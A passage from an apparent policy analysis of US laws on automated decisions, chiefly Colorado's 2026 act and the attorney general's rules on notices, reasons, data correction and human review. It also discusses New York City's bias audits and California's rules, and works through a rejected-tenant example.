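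Deciding what should follow from a low ratio is harder. Wright and colleagues suggest a legal minimum but accept that any number would be arbitrary. A fixed minimum of 0.8 would rule out the tool in the invented example even if the job could not be done without the licence. A duty to investigate a low ratio, and to justify it or change the tool, would avoid this. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of such tools. Its ban provides a consequence that New York's law lacks, but proving a breach still requires figures like New York's.

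Even a better-drafted law would have limits. People may decline to state their race, and seventeen applicants are too few for a reliable rate. As in Amsterdam, an audit also would not show a rejected woman that the tool had misread the date on her licence.

A strict audit law may also lead employers to give up their tools. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had done so for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others had become wary. Whether candidates gain depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the software, which the law does not require anyone to measure. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers also report on this alternative to the software. The audit formula would work for recruiters too, since it needs only the number of applicants and the number selected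 in each group.

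## Colorado drops system duties and keeps individual disclosure

New York City's law covers only tools for hiring and promotion. Colorado's legislature went much further in 2024 with Senate Bill 24-205, which would have required organisations to manage the risk that AI systems would discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, benefits and other important matters. It never took effect. Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces it from 1 January 2027, drops those duties and mainly gives people information and rights concerning decisions about them.

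The AI company xAI had sued over the 2024 act, and on 27 April 2026 Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions. It also lists company lobbying and working groups led by the governor as factors in the change. Legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1 on 12 May. The governor signed it on 14 May.

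### What the legislature removed

The law firm Davis Polk says the new act leaves out, among other things, risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed disclosures to consumers and the duty of reasonable care. The impact assessments would have been annual, according to a guide by the vendor GLACIS (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but older anti-discrimination laws still apply |
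| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Not required |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, and how far the system contributed | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Wrong data | Right to correct it | Right to correct it |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

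In Amsterdam, officials approved assessments of this kind for a model whose bias then reversed in a live trial, so Colorado's assessments might also have missed a good deal. The new act does not require them. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations, and both must keep records for three years, but neither has to look for unknown limitations. Insurers are an exception, because a separate Colorado law already prohibits unfair discrimination through their algorithms and predictive models.

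People can still sue over discrimination under the older laws, and the new act divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. But plaintiffs would have to find evidence of a discriminatory pattern without the assessments that might have recorded it.

The 2024 act would also have made deployers state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, much as American lenders must. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not use the phrase "principal reasons". Its nearest equivalent is "the principal factors used to generate the output", which it makes available to a person reviewing the decision but not to the person affected. An organisation could arguably comply with the bill's literal wording by writing, "We refused your application after an automated system scored it."

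### Reasons return in the draft rules

The legislature left the details of the notice to the attorney general. On 11 August 2026, his office, the Colorado Department of Law, published a draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The draft restored the duty to give principal reasons. As under Regulation B, an organisation could not meet that duty merely by stating that a decision followed its internal standards.

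The August draft required more in some respects than a federal credit notice does. If a score was a principal reason, the deployer had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score, led to a higher deposit. If the reason was an inference, such as a guess about a job applicant's social class from his past jobs and where he lives, the deployer had to identify the inference and its source data. The deployer also had to name any fact that triggered an automatic refusal and any needed information that was missing.

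But the draft set a low standard for specificity, accepting "credit score and length of employment" and even "health condition information". An applicant given only the second reason would not learn which condition had counted against him. Neither statement has to include the weight given to each fact or what would have been enough for a favorable decision.

Law firms reported that deployers would break the law if they could not explain their decisions. Fisher Phillips concluded that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for an individual result. Two clauses in the August draft support this reading. Under them, a deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. The CFPB had taken the same position on credit before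 it withdrew its circulars.

These clauses would not settle which reasons are the principal ones. The draft does not prescribe a method, so a deployer with a black-box model could calculate Shapley values against any baseline it chose. A deployer could also withhold information as a trade secret if it told the person it was doing so. A deployer that could explain its decision might therefore lawfully refuse to do so by claiming secrecy, while one that was unable to explain it would be in breach. Unlike the European ruling in CK's case, Colorado's act sets out no procedure for weighing such a claim.

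Under the draft, some people would get no reasons. An organisation that had to send a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act needed only to add information about the system and the person's rights. In the draft's example, an employer uses software and data from a consumer reporting agency to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The other 77 receive the federal notice, which does not have to explain why the employer rejected them. The draft was more lenient than the state act, which allows this only for lenders whose federal notice also meets the state's requirements. Landlords often buy similar reports on prospective tenants, so many people could be refused a home without being told why.

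### One rejected tenant's notice

Suppose a landlord's software scores an applicant using only her application form and references from earlier landlords, so no federal notice is due. Under the August draft, she might receive this:

> We have refused your application to rent Apartment 4. An automated system scored your application, and an employee read the score and your form before deciding. The main reason is your score of 38 out of 100. The system inferred from your rental history and length of employment that you were likely to pay your rent late. You can use this link to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You can also request your personal data, correct anything inaccurate and, to the extent commercially reasonable, have a person review and reconsider the decision.

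The notice tells her to look at her rental history, but not what is in it. Her next step would be to request the data. Imagine that the landlord requires at least 50 points and calculates the score like this:

score = 50 − 10 × late payments + 4 × years in current job

The file shows two late payments and two years in her job, so she scores 50 − 20 + 8 = 38. If both late payments belong to someone else with her name, her correct score is 58 and she qualifies. If only one does, her correct score is 48 and she still doesn't qualify. She can find out without knowing the formula, because the draft entitles her to have the landlord decide again with the correct data and send her the result. If the landlord got the entries from someone else and has no documents to support them, her statement that they are wrong is enough.

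| What she might want to do | Her position under the August draft |
|---|---|
| Remove a late payment that was not hers | She can see the entry, correct it and have the decision made again |
| Find out what score would have been enough | The notice need not tell her |
| Dispute the score itself | She cannot demand a correction, because the act exempts scores and predictions, but she can ask for human review |
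| Check that the stated reasons are true | The landlord must be accurate, but she has no right to test the system |
| Learn whether the system refuses one group more often | The landlord does not have to measure this |
| Sue over a missing or vague notice | The act gives her no right to sue |

The draft encouraged but did not require deployers to give people statistics, such as the five most common results and how many people received each. These statistics would not show how often the results were wrong.

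Delays could keep her from benefiting from her most useful right. The landlord has 30 days to send the notice, and the draft allowed 45 days to answer her request for data and another 45 to complete a review. The process could therefore take 120 days, even if she replied immediately at every step. The draft would suspend an adverse decision during correction or review "where possible", but a landlord is unlikely to keep an apartment empty for four months.

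### The right to human review

Under the act, a reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to conduct a review. She must consider the relevant evidence and not simply accept the system's output. The August draft added that she should be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible, and that no automated system could assist her. The doctors in Jabbour's experiment also had training and authority, but accepted many wrong diagnoses.

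An organisation may refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable. The draft required the organisation to prove this with specific evidence, taking into account factors such as the harm to the person, the cost and its own size. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if someone suffered a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", and applied this presumption to a low-income tenant whose landlord did not renew her lease. The applicant for Apartment 4 can still look elsewhere, so she might not benefit from it.

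The reviewer's task would depend on the complaint. In one version of the lease example, the system has no record that an investigation cleared the tenant of breaking her rental agreement, so the reviewer considers her evidence of this. In another, the data are correct and show that she has always paid in full and on time, so the reviewer suspects a fault in the system and has to examine it. One tenant's complaint could uncover a fault that affects other people, though the draft did not require the landlord to reopen their cases.

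In a third example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and is not required to do more. The customer learns that the shop applied its rule correctly, but nobody has considered whether the rule led to the wrong decision in her case.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, wanted businesses to be able to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as rejections for jobs or credit cards, if the notice clearly stated the criteria that led to the decision. The explanation would then replace the review, which would be little help to someone wrongly rejected under those criteria. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed by a graduate student, treats explanation and review as complementary, arguing that people need to know the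 grounds of a decision before they can investigate what may be wrong and raise a serious objection.

### Cost, feasibility and the demand for stronger duties

The attorney general's office revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, accepting some of the changes but arguing that parts of the draft were impossible to comply with. The draft required deployers to name every source of a person's data, including the sources used by their vendors and data brokers. Deployers that did not hold the relevant data had 15 days to give the person a list of every third party that did. The Chamber asked that deployers be allowed to name only the kinds of sources, such as "public records".

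Crenshaw has a fair point about suppliers further up the chain, since a small landlord may have no way to find out where a data broker got an entry. But naming only the kind of source would make mistakes harder to correct. If the applicant for Apartment 4 learned only that the report of her late payments came from "landlord references", she wouldn't know which former landlord to call.

The Chamber also opposed giving people their scores, because fraudsters or competitors could use them to reconstruct a model. Counterfactual explanations carry the same risk. The Chamber favored disclosing the categories of data behind a score instead, but the tenant's notice already contains those.

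Crenshaw objected that the state had published no cost estimate, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints about timing from technology and banking groups, which also feared conflicts with existing laws. The cost objection is stronger against a requirement to trace data through a chain of suppliers than against a requirement to give reasons, which American lenders already do. Giving reasons would be a larger change for an employer whose vendor has never produced them.

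Before the August draft, the consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the attorney general to cover a broader range of decisions and to require risk assessments before anyone used a system. Such rules would have restored something close to what the legislature had just removed, and a court might well have found that the attorney general lacked the power to issue them. At the October hearing, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

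### Who must send a notice

The act applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Employers have a harder time exempting themselves under Colorado's rules than under New York's. The October draft presumed that a system had influenced a decision if a decision-maker had reviewed its output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw objected that this presumption would apply even when the reviewer had reached the same conclusion independently.

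The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the rules presume that an automated system influenced a decision if the deployer reviews a person's score, rank or recommendation before or during the decision. An employer can rebut this presumption by showing that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate can probably rebut it, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking further cannot.

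This gives employers a reason to let people exercise real judgement and to keep records of how they did so. But an employer that believes it can rebut the presumption may decide not to send a notice, and the candidate would then have no way of knowing there was anything to question.

Staney describes the adopted notice as explaining the part the tool played and does not mention principal reasons, so some of the August wording may not have survived. The adopted rules keep the 45-day limit for human review and the ban on using AI to assist it, and allow 15 days to answer a request for more information.

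### Fraud, secrecy and enforcement

The act's definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A separate clause excuses organisations from giving explanations that would compromise fraud-prevention programmes required by law. Detailed reasons could help fraudsters avoid detection, but a system like Michigan's for detecting unemployment fraud might fall within the exemption, leaving people it wrongly accused without the act's rights to reasons or review.

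Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must generally give the organisation 60 days to fix it before taking action, though he may skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The 60-day requirement expires in 2030. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to GLACIS. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of a full-time employee's time.

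Enforcement is also on hold because of xAI's lawsuit. Mills (2026) notes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the company challenged the earlier act, but that the suspension of enforcement outlasted it. According to Staney, a court order prevents enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Unless that period has ended by 1 January, an organisation that ignores the new notice requirements on that date will face no immediate action under the act.

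### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If an employee did all this for the Apartment 4 application, California's rules would not apply to the landlord. In Colorado, the presumption would apply to the landlord once she looked at the score, and the landlord would need evidence of her work to rebut it. California also exempts most small businesses, while Colorado's act applies to organisations of any size.

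California gives broader rights to the people its rules do cover. Before using the system, the business must tell them how it works and how to opt out. Afterwards, they can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision.

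It also need not offer the opt-out for a tool that only assesses people's ability for a job or a place in education, if the tool works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on this exception with any confidence, an employer would have to test the tool across many applicants, because explaining a single rejection could not show that the tool meets these conditions.
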